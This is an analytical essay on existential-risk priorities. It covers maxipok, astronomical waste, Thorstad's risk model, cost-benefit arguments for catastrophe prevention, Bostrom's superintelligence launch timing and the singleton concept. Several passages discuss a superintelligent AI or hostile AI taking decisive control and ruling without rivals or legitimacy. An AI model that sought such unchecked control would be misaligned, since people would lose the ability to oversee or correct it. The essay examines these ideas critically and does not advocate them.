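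The objection is partly right. One counterexample doesn't refute a rule of thumb, and the paper's abstract presents maxipok as making existential risk the "sole priority", which goes beyond Bostrom's "dominant consideration". Its precise version of maxipok is also demanding, since it requires that in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any act that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. Showing that exceptions exist doesn't help anyone recognise one in advance. It is also compatible with a weaker Dichotomy, on which *most* of the things that could become permanent would destroy nearly all of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes. The world government might be one of them. An authoritarian regime that nobody could ever remove might well destroy far more than the stipulated 5 per cent.

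Still, a rule of thumb can be a bad one if its mistakes are large and predictable. Maxipok goes wrong in decisions where a small gain in safety brings a lasting loss of something else. One such decision, whether to found a permanent world government, is about as important as decisions get, so working well in smaller cases would be a poor defence of the rule.

MacAskill and Assadi would replace Maxipok with the broader rule of avoiding bad lock-ins and improving any that occur. A lock-in is a state that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Their rule is harder to agree on, because American and Chinese officials can both want to avoid killing everyone without sharing a view of which values should last. *Beyond Maxipok*, a post on LessWrong, takes a middle position. It treats avoiding existential risk as necessary but not sufficient for a great future, and proposes also aiming for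 a good process of collective reflection, without yet committing to any particular version.

Maxipok can be hard to apply, however. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short version of the paper, objected that nobody knows which acts reduce the risk. To reduce the danger from AI, a government might slow development down, or speed it up so that careful developers build advanced AI first, and supporters of either policy can claim to be following maxipok. The rule is therefore a reasonable first filter for a donor choosing between causes, but a poor way to settle disputes about what to do within a cause.

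### Maxipok outside the community

Most people who argue about maxipok by name, including Bostrom, MacAskill and Beckstead, have worked on effective altruism or existential risk. The rule had a chance to reach a wider audience when it appeared in the abstract and keywords of a 2013 article in *Global Policy*. Yet the word is hard to find in economics, risk analysis, law and public policy, and no known statute, regulation or official guideline contains it. Members of the community have adapted the rule, but there is little sign that outsiders have even used it in an argument.

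The rule hasn't clearly spread under other names either. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act doesn't require officials to put catastrophic risks first, and the people who signed the 2023 statement on AI asked only for extinction risk to be one priority among others.

Officials and analysts already have several rules for risky decisions. In cost-benefit analysis, they choose the option with the largest expected net benefit. US presidents have required agencies to use it for major regulations since 1981. Under the precautionary principle, they act against serious harm without waiting for proof of danger. Governments endorsed a version of this principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Minimax regret resembles maximin, but compares regrets instead of outcomes, so they choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is the gap between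 its result and the best result available in the same circumstances.

These rules can disagree. Suppose a regulator must permit, restrict or ban a new technology that has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, and has put a value on each result:

| Option | If safe (98%) | If dangerous (2%) | Expected value | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | +100 | −1,000 | +78 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
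| Restrict | +70 | −50 | +67.6 | −50 | 50 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Cost-benefit analysis favours permitting the technology, minimax regret favours restricting it, and maximin favours a ban. A precautionary regulator would restrict or ban it, depending on how much proof of safety she wanted. If none of the possible outcomes comes close to an existential catastrophe, maxipok counts them all as OK and gives her no reason to prefer any of the three options.

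Suppose that permitting a technology carries a one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction, restricting it carries half that chance, and banning it carries none. Maxipok favours the ban, however large the benefits lost. Cost-benefit analysis could lead to the same answer if it counted everyone who might ever live. Bostrom's lowest estimate of the future at stake is 10¹⁶ lives, so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten million lives.

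Economists rarely value the future that way. As Bostrom noted in 2013, the Stern Review on climate change used an extinction probability of 0.1 per cent a year, about 9.5 per cent over a century, to weight future benefits. If that rate never changed, humanity's expected remaining lifespan would be a thousand years, even if the Earth stayed habitable for a billion. The Review also took the rate as given, so an analyst using it would see no benefit in a policy that made extinction less likely unless she lowered the rate to match.

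An official who adopted maxipok would also have to set aside most of her job. A health minister has duties to current patients, must treat regions fairly, and has to stay within the law and her budget. She could use maxipok to decide whether to build a hospital in the north or the south only if she could work out which would do more to prevent human extinction. Beckstead, in an article for the Global Priorities Project, an effective altruist research group, says his discussion won't attend to "deontological, virtue-theoretic, or justice-related considerations", meaning questions about duties and rights, good character, and fairness. A philosopher can reasonably leave these out of an argument about impartial good, but a minister has to answer for them in parliament and sometimes in court.

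Following maxipok could require overriding other people's rights. In 2002, Bostrom defended using force to stop a dangerous technology, but only in extreme cases, and he suggested compensating the people of the country attacked. The justification for such force depends on a forecast that nobody can check in time, and in 2013 he warned that governments could exploit speculative dangers to excuse aggression or oppressive security bureaucracies. Cost-benefit analysts also make doubtful forecasts, but outsiders can dispute their figures and later compare many of them with what happened.

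An elected official would also get little credit for following maxipok. Bostrom describes existential safety as a public good that markets and states undersupply, because most of the people who would benefit haven't been born. A government that wanted to take extinction more seriously could give it more weight in the cost-benefit analyses it already produces, or limit how much extinction risk any project may add. Either step would bring it closer to Bostrom's aim without requiring it to adopt his rule.

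## Astronomical waste as an argument for policy

Bostrom's 2003 article on astronomical waste, the lives lost by settling the universe late, first argues for speeding up technology but ends by arguing for caution. His conclusion depends little on the article's enormous population figures and heavily on how long humanity would last.

### From stars to lives

Stars give off energy that nobody uses, and a civilisation that had spread among them could use it to support people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. If each lived for a hundred years, or about three billion seconds, about 3 × 10¹³ people would be born every second, and each second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean that many fewer lives. Bostrom puts the loss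 at more than ten trillion lives a second.

His other figure assumes simulated people instead of biological ones. He uses estimates that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that the human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could then power 10²⁵ simulated minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸. If each simulated life also lasts a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. Bostrom gives this as about 10²⁹ lives a second, though dividing 10³⁸ by the number of seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10²⁸.

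The case for acting on these figures depends on several moral premises. The future lives must be worth living on average. Their value must add up, so that a happy person counts for as much in a crowded universe as in an empty one. A life must count about equally whenever someone lives it, although Bostrom allows for slight discounting of the future. And the absence of a person who could have existed must count as a loss, which is the premise Narveson rejected. If these premises hold, a utilitarian seems to have an overwhelming reason to hasten settlement, because bringing it forward by one second would create ten trillion lives, more good than any ordinary charity could do.

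### Why safety beats speed

Bostrom then compares the loss from settling late with the loss from never settling. If, for simplicity, a settled supercluster lasted one billion years and were equally valuable in each of them, settling ten million years late would lose 1 per cent of the total. Raising the probability of settlement by one percentage point would gain the same amount in expectation, so it would be worth a ten-million-year delay. Bostrom says "over 10 million years" because galaxies last for billions of years.

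A realistic delay in technology of ten years would lose one part in a hundred million of the future's potential value. A utilitarian should accept that loss if it lowers existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four", and this reasoning underlies maxipok.

The population figures cancel out of the calculation because they multiply both sides equally. The result depends on the length of the future and on the assumption that the percentage point comes off the *total* probability that humanity never settles the universe. Preventing a catastrophe this century achieves that reduction only if a later catastrophe wouldn't end humanity anyway.

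Since delay turned out to matter so little, the meaning of the phrase has shifted. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on *Astronomical Waste* keeps Bostrom's definition, but notes that writers who use the phrase to support longtermism typically mean failed or flawed settlement. In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written papers with Bostrom, used it for what would be lost if an asteroid wiped out humanity. For that meaning the entry suggests "astronomical stakes", which Bostrom used as the title of a 2015 talk. The entry also roughly estimates how much the two kinds of loss differ. The universe is about ten billion years old, so a year's delay should lose roughly one part in ten billion of what is attainable, and a decade's delay a billionth. A 0.1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade means an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

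### Thorstad's objection

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value. He grants total utilitarianism and expected-value reasoning and challenges only the assumptions about risk, so his objection should trouble even people who accept all of Bostrom's moral premises.

His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, has two quantities. Every century of human existence is worth v, and in every century there is the same probability r that humanity goes extinct. Humanity survives the present century with probability 1 − r, the next one as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

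V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …]

Call the sum in brackets S. Each term is (1 − r) times the one before it, so S = (1 − r)(1 + S), which gives S = (1 − r)/r. Hence

V = v(1 − r)/r

If existential risk is 20 per cent a century, the whole future is worth four times as much as the present century. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999 times as much.

Suppose a government cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and later risks stay the same. This raises the probability that humanity survives the century by fr. If humanity survives, it gains a century worth v and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, for a total of v/r. The gain from the policy is therefore fr × v/r, or fv.

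The risk cancels out because a higher r leaves more danger to remove but also shortens the expected future. Cutting the risk from 20 to 18 per cent is worth a tenth of a century, and so is cutting it from 0.2 to 0.18 per cent. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one extra century. Per percentage point removed, safety work is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking one point off a 20 per cent risk gains a twentieth of a century, while taking one point off a 2 per cent risk gains half a century. This is awkward for the field, because many people who think existential risk reduction has astronomical value also think the risk is very high. Ord puts it at one in six by 2100.

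Suppose a project cuts a 20 per cent existential risk this century by a trillionth of its size. If surviving the century guaranteed a future of 10¹⁶ lives, Bostrom's lowest estimate, the project would save 2,000 lives in expectation. In Thorstad's model, the gain is worth only a trillionth of a century, or a hundredth of one life if a century contains about ten billion lives.

Assuming that every century has the same value weakens Bostrom's argument, which depends on the future being much bigger than the present. Thorstad therefore also lets the value grow. If humanity expanded in all directions at a steady speed, the space it occupied would grow with the cube of time, and its value might too. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would then be worth about 60 times the value of the present century at a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, but about 75 million times at 0.2 per cent. Growth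 adds far more when the risk is low, because humanity has to survive long enough to benefit from it. At 20 per cent a century, the probability of lasting a hundred centuries is about one in five billion. Even light takes tens of millions of years to cross the supercluster, so a constant risk that high would make the settled supercluster Bostrom describes almost impossible.

### If the danger passes

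The best reply is that the risk won't stay constant. Carl Sagan thought that technological civilisations go through a "time of perils", in which they can destroy themselves but haven't yet learned not to. Suppose this lasts for N centuries, counting the present one, and that the risk per century then falls permanently from r to a much lower level, s. The future after the danger is worth F = v(1 − s)/s, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

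fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹F

The first part is the gain during the dangerous centuries and can never exceed v. The second part is the added chance of surviving this century, fr, times the chance of surviving the other dangerous ones, times the value of the safe future. If the danger lasts two centuries at 20 per cent and the risk then falls to 0.1 per cent, F is 999v. A 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is then worth about 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999v, or 16 centuries. Other assumptions give very different results, shown here in units of v:

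| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Reducing risk is very valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent daily risk of death. One faces it for a weekend and should do nearly anything to survive. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy the time she has.

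He doubts the usual reasons for expecting the danger to be short. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains in much detail how this would happen or how much it would lower the risk. More international unity would help, because each country now suffers only part of the harm from a global disaster. But India and China each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's population, so uniting the world would multiply the value of safety to either of them by less than seven. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that rich societies spend more on safety because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. In his model, consumption creates the risk, whereas most of the field's pessimists worry about technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. Settling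 other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at one in ten thousand, and an engineered plague or a hostile AI could probably reach Mars.

Thorstad leaves out one other way the danger might end, in which advanced AI puts civilisation under a single authority that can manage every risk. He thinks this possibility raises too many questions about AI to settle in the same paper. The omission is large, because many people who worry about AI think the danger is most likely to end this way.

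His criticisms make the time of perils doubtful but don't show that it's false, and a doubtful hypothesis can still dominate an expected-value calculation. Someone who gives only a 1 per cent chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of one in a million per century should still value the 10 per cent cut at about 160 centuries, nearly all of it from that one scenario. So Thorstad's model doesn't refute the astronomical argument, but it means a government acting on that argument would be relying on an optimistic guess about the safety of centuries that nobody can observe.

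### Why governments left the argument alone

There is no sign that any government weighed the argument and rejected it, so the explanation has to come from how governments normally decide.

Governments discount the future. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the White House office that reviews regulations has told agencies to discount costs and benefits at 3 and 7 per cent a year, partly because money spent now could have earned a return elsewhere and partly because people prefer benefits sooner. At 3 per cent, saving a life a century from now counts for about a nineteenth as much as saving one today. After 1,800 years, the 10²³ people of Bostrom's settled supercluster would together count for less than one living person. The discounting that Bostrom allows for is far slighter. Many philosophers think it wrong to care less about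 people merely because they live later, but an official who stopped discounting for extinction would have to explain why she still did it for dams and pensions.

Without discounting, the sums become absurdly large. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) gives a calculation that values every present and future life at $50,000, which puts the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion. Spending up to $750 trillion a year to prevent an asteroid strike would then make economic sense, though that is more than nine times the world economy.

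Officials also have duties to people alive now. Shulman and Thornley describe what a government would do if it treated the non-existence of future generations as an overwhelming moral loss. It could pay researchers large salaries to avoid slightly risky technologies, and build underground colonies whose residents would be permanently cut off and trained to restart civilisation. It would have to pay for this by raising taxes and cutting pensions, medical care and parks. Very cautious regulation might also deprive people alive today of cures for diseases.

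The argument also attaches vast value to changes in probability too small for anyone to detect. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. A hundred-millionth of 10¹⁶ lives is 100 million. No official could tell, before or after adopting a policy, whether it produced such a change, yet on this argument believing that it did would justify almost any sacrifice. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the greatest influences on his views about AI. But in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) he recalls writing in 2016 that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians taking this calculation literally.

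Finally, voters would have to agree. Shulman and Thornley call a policy built on the longtermist premise "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government couldn't adopt and sustain it. Most citizens have only limited concern for future generations, though that can change. In one survey they cite, 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. The figure rose to 50 per cent when researchers prompted people to think about the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's. People who judge extinction uniquely bad in a survey may still be unwilling to give up a pension to prevent it.

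### The ordinary cost-benefit case

The argument did reach professional risk analysts. In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Matheny (2007) pointed out that preventing an unlikely extinction could have a high expected value because it protects all future lives. Using asteroid defence as his example, he concluded that even if humanity expected to die out within a generation, the usual valuations of a life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on it.

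Shulman and Thornley object that Matheny counted all future lives and then judged the result against the cost-effectiveness thresholds that agencies use for ordinary projects. If governments funded everything that passed such a test, they would spend more than most citizens would accept. Shulman and Thornley recommend using the standard method throughout and counting benefits to the present generation. Others in the community had already tried something similar. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018), Gregory Lewis estimated that if all 7.6 billion people then alive died at once, they would lose 247 billion years of life, about 32.5 years each.

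Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. The probability that at least one happens is 1 − (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 per cent, which is equivalent to 1.85 per cent a decade. Five billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

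Shulman and Thornley then list measures the US government could fund, including vaccine prototypes, better laboratory security, research on AI safety, and a network to detect new pathogens in waste water. They estimate that these measures would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. US agencies value a saved life by how much people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that all of it arrives after ten years and discount it at 7 per cent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive. Under assumptions they consider more realistic (a risk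 reduction of half a percentage point, $11.8 million a life and a 3 per cent discount rate), the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

The method is conventional, but it relies on two unconventional inputs. The first is Ord's estimates of risk, so an official who trusts the method could still reject the conclusion because she doubts his figures. The second is the programme's effect on the probability of a global catastrophe, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and to agree that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. The programme would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 percentage points on their most cautious assumptions, and about 0.025 on their more realistic valuation.

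Their case for the pandemic measures is firmer because it doesn't rely on forecasting anything unprecedented. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century, and one estimate puts COVID-19's cost to the United States at $16 trillion. Lowering the annual probability of another such pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures would cost.

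Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk almost as much as a longtermist policy would, because both would fund the best measures and further spending has diminishing returns. Suppose that a dangerous engineered pathogen has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and, if it escapes, a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, making the total risk 1 per cent. Safer research that halved the chance of escape would lower the total risk by half a percentage point. If a detection network had already halved the chance of an escape causing a catastrophe, the same change would lower the total risk by only a quarter of a point.

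Refuges for rebuilding civilisation are an exception, since they would save very few of the people alive today. For these, Shulman and Thornley would count what citizens are willing to pay on moral grounds. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to try to persuade the public to pay more, but not to press governments to spend more than the public supports. Shulman, whose use of "astronomical waste" appears in the wiki, now recommends that the argument influence government decisions only through voters' preferences.

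### Superintelligence and the people alive today

Bostrom has since made his own argument from the interests of existing people, and it favours taking much larger risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when humanity should launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

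In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. After a successful launch, her yearly risk of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x must be below 97 per cent. If success only raised life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

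The choice isn't really between launching now and never, because safety research may lower the risk over time. Waiting costs the average person about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying in each year. On Bostrom's formula, people should wait until the probability of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and k is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 20 per cent a year, k is 0.223 and the threshold is about 9.8 per cent. The best delay is then a little over seven years if the initial risk is 50 per cent, and zero if it is 5 per cent. If research reduces the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the threshold rises to 69 per cent, because waiting lowers the risk so little while people keep dying.

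Most of the complications Bostrom adds change the delay by only a few years. He includes a degree of risk aversion taken from health economics, since most people wouldn't stake their life on a coin toss to double it. Applied to the simple choice between 40 and 1,400 years, this lowers the threshold only from 97 to about 93 per cent. Another model assumes that safety research speeds up once the finished system exists and researchers can test it. This often favours reaching that stage fast and then pausing for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes or never ending.

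*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) doesn't retract Bostrom's 2003 article, which it cites for the point that very long delays can be best if future generations count. Bostrom also wrote in 2003 that if some existing people might live long enough to enjoy a settled universe, someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance safety against speed. The 2026 paper puts numbers on that balance. In a preface, he says that he had planned to analyse the timing from the impersonal point of view as well, but put this off to keep the paper shorter and might never do it. The economics blog Marginal Revolution shared the abstract in a February post, *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), so at least one audience outside the field met the argument about existing people without the impersonal analysis.

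Häggström thinks it matters that Bostrom published only the half of the analysis that covers existing people. He accuses Bostrom of preparing a motte-and-bailey defence, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. On his account, readers will conclude that humanity should hurry, and Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. The accusation is somewhat unfair, since the paper's subtitle states the restriction and Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But Häggström is right that a policymaker can't act on half an analysis. If future generations count even slightly, the 2003 calculation applies to them, and a small reduction in the risk of extinction far outweighs a few years' delay.

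Häggström also disputes the paper's account of what existing people want. Many of them care about descendants who haven't been born, but Bostrom's section on concern for others covers only people already alive. Häggström doubts, though he offers no survey, that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to a thousand. His objection points to a difference in method. Shulman and Thornley start from what people actually pay to avoid small risks, whereas Bostrom works out what people should want if they were maximising their own well-being. Bostrom's thresholds also depend on centuries of extra life, while Shulman and Thornley mention lost cures only as a drawback of excessive caution.

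Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a risk. In Bostrom's models, an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old can have different interests in the launch date, but the models can't determine who is entitled to choose that date for both.

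## The singleton: a world with one highest decision-maker

Many people who worry about AI think the dangerous period could end with a single authority managing every risk on behalf of civilisation. Bostrom calls such an arrangement a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and to effectively control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition leaves open how the agency came to power, whether its subjects accept it, and whether it is human.

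### From world republics to moral codes

A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A friendly superintelligent machine would be one if nobody could threaten it or block its plans. So would a "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it was superintelligent, if it came to dominate the world.

Other examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values, Bostrom would count them together as one agency. A moral code that told its followers to favour one another could also create a singleton. Once enough people followed it and could reliably spot anyone who didn't, a merchant who had never cared for the code would adopt it, because otherwise nobody would lend to him or buy from him. The result would be a singleton if everyone eventually joined and the code was detailed enough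 to make them act together towards common goals.

A singleton can contain great variety, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives may choose its goals. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, such as a ban on certain weapons, and be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom therefore warns against assuming that every singleton would be rigid, unimaginative and prone to micromanaging, like a large human bureaucracy.

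A government of the entire Earth wouldn't be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach, because it would have rivals it didn't control. It could also stop being a singleton without changing any of its laws, if its Martian settlers declared independence and could defend themselves. Several singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

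Distance also limits the kind of singleton that could last. A radio message takes about three to 22 minutes to reach Mars but more than four years to reach the nearest star, so a government on Earth could hardly run a settlement there by sending orders. An interstellar singleton would more plausibly depend on shared values, or on copies of one machine with the same goals, so Bostrom's stranger examples may matter most in the long run.

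### What it is for, and how it could go wrong

Bostrom lists four coordination problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve.

Arms races are the most familiar problem a singleton might solve. They are expensive even when they don't end in war, and future weapons might cause extinction. Another is a race to colonise space. The economist Robin Hanson modelled one and found that, without a singleton, the colonists would use up the resources they were competing for. Settlers who put everything into sending out more probes would spread faster than those who stopped to build something worthwhile.

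The third problem is extreme inequality. A state, a small elite or one person might gain a decisive lead through superintelligence or molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom), then harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. The winner might well become a singleton itself. Bostrom is in effect recommending one singleton as protection against another, because one set up beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

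Finally, evolution could take a bad direction. If minds that never rest or enjoy anything did more work than other minds and made more copies of themselves, competition would gradually fill the world with them, even though nobody wanted that. A singleton could change which traits succeed, for instance by taxing or forbidding that kind of copying.

The main danger is that the singleton turns out to be bad. If a single state ruins its economy today, its people can emigrate, other states can overtake or invade it, and inventions and ideas can come in from abroad. A singleton has no outside world to provide these remedies. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, but this safeguard depends on the singleton already being good. He adds that some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy, and that trying to create one by force among powerful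 rivals could do great harm, as could trying to prevent one in some situations.

The 2002 paper lists several singletons among its existential disasters, under plainer names. Bostrom describes a "misguided world government" that halts progress, a "repressive totalitarian global regime", and a takeover by an upload that stops anyone else from uploading. The paper classes the first as a crunch and the other two as shrieks. So a singleton can be either the best protection against existential catastrophe or an existential catastrophe, depending on its goals.

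### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom thinks this is more likely true than not, but gives no probability or date.

His historical argument is that people have organised themselves on ever larger scales, from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. The international relations scholar Alexander Wendt cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. There are about 200 now. On a logarithmic scale, that is about three-fifths of the way to a single community in 3,000 years, and the rest would take about another 2,000 at the same average rate. But the count has risen lately. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 today, largely because empires broke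 up. The trend is therefore weak evidence that the last few powers will merge into one.

The argument that a singleton will form depends more on technology. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control and AI would help a central authority, though Bostrom says cryptography could make some kinds of singleton harder to form. A power with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could also stop others from catching up. Bostrom thinks a catastrophe might create support for a singleton, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and then the United Nations. But neither body came close to being a singleton. The UN's charter gives five countries a veto over the use of force, so the organisation can't restrain the powers most able to start a world war.

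Bostrom adds that a singleton with good enough security technology might last for ever. This helps the hypothesis more than he spells out. If a permanent singleton had a 2 per cent chance of forming in each century, the chance that one had formed would pass 50 per cent after 35 centuries and keep rising. The same reasoning applies to outcomes that would rule a singleton out, such as extinction or the spread of independent civilisations too far apart for anyone to unite. Whether the hypothesis is true therefore depends on which irreversible change happens first.

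The columnist Kenneth Silber also cites space settlement as a reason for doubt in Splice Today's *A Future World Order* (2024). He thinks colonies, genetic engineering and implants might produce societies too different to fit into one system, and that any singleton would provoke a backlash. He notes that political and religious movements split more often than they merge. This is a good objection to a singleton that depends on agreement, but it has less force against one that depends on a technological lead, because its opponents couldn't do much about it.

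### What a political scientist could observe

Bostrom says that all singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. Singletons otherwise differ widely, and this shared ability is hard to detect. If the great powers fought no wars for fifty years, a singleton could explain the peace, but so could nuclear deterrence, a league of peaceful republics, or luck. An observer might find no sign at all of a singleton like Bostrom's almost invisible machine.

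One successful rebellion is enough to show that an agency is not a singleton, but no number of failed rebellions could prove that it can prevent every threat. The coordination test is also hard to apply, because independent states can solve some global problems by themselves. Nearly all of them joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The ability to coordinate therefore comes in degrees, but being a singleton doesn't, and Bostrom doesn't say how much coordination is enough.

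Writers within the community have loosened the definition in different ways. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on the singleton, requires only that humanity behave "roughly like a coherent agent", and drops the requirement that a singleton be able to defeat rivals. LessWrong's *Singleton* entry keeps that requirement, but says that a singleton needn't support a civilisation and might destroy it on coming to power.

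The concept works better as a simplifying assumption in arguments about the very long run. Bostrom uses it this way in *Superintelligence* to define the "wise-singleton sustainability threshold". According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary, a set of abilities passes the threshold if a wise singleton with those abilities could take over much of the accessible universe. "Wise" means patient and alert to existential risks, and "singleton" means internally coordinated and without opponents. The threshold seems low, and human intelligence is probably already enough to pass it. If so, humanity lacks unity and patience more than it lacks ability. The argument only assumes an actor without rivals, so it doesn't matter that nobody has ever observed one.

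### World states, hegemons and unipolar worlds

Scholars of international relations already had several words for concentrated power, each tied to something they could look for.

| Term | What it describes | What an observer can check | What "singleton" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolarity | One state has far more power than any other | Shares of military spending and economic output | The power to stop rivals from ever catching up |
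| Hegemony | One state leads and sets rules that others mostly follow | Whose rules other states adopt, and who pays to uphold them | The power to overrule states that stop following |
| World government | One government rules everyone on Earth | Legislatures, courts, taxes and police | Rule without a government, by a machine or a shared code |
| World state | A worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence | Whether states may still go to war on their own authority | Rulers nobody accepts as legitimate, and rivals beyond the Earth |

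A unipolar world falls far short of a singleton, as the years after the Soviet collapse of 1991 show. In the mid-2000s the United States accounted for more than 40 per cent of the world's military spending, yet it couldn't stop North Korea from testing a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The world state comes closest to Bostrom's idea, and its best-known theorist is Wendt. *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003) starts from Max Weber's definition of the state as the holder of a monopoly on legitimate organised violence. Such a state has a single source of force, subjects who think its rule is right, the exclusive right to enforce the law, and enough common identity to act as one agent. To form a world state, countries would have to stop seeing one another as routine physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and accept binding decisions about the use of their joint force.

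A world state could look quite unlike a national one. Wendt thinks it could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members, use national armies instead of a single UN force, and do without a leader who has the last word. He says the European Union was already close to meeting the requirements for its own region, and that a "completed" EU covering the globe would be a world state.

Wendt proposes a mechanism that would produce a world state, whereas Bostrom mostly extrapolates. Individuals and groups struggle to make others recognise them as equals. While no authority stands above states, this struggle can lead to war, and competition for security makes weapons ever more destructive. Eventually it becomes too dangerous for states to deny one another recognition, and their people start to identify with a larger group. Wendt describes five stages, from a bare system of states to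 a world state, each a response to the instability of the one before. He expects the process to continue past the federation of peaceful republics that Immanuel Kant hoped for, because a great power could still use force without answering to anyone. He guesses that a world state will emerge in 100 to 200 years, but says the theory doesn't depend on this estimate.

Some singletons wouldn't be world states. A tyrant who ruled the planet by fear alone would have a singleton, but Wendt wouldn't call it a state because it would lack legitimacy. The same goes for rule by a hostile AI. "Singleton" is therefore the better word for covering every way that power might end up in one place. But Bostrom's definition ignores legitimacy, which is one of the things political scientists most want to explain.

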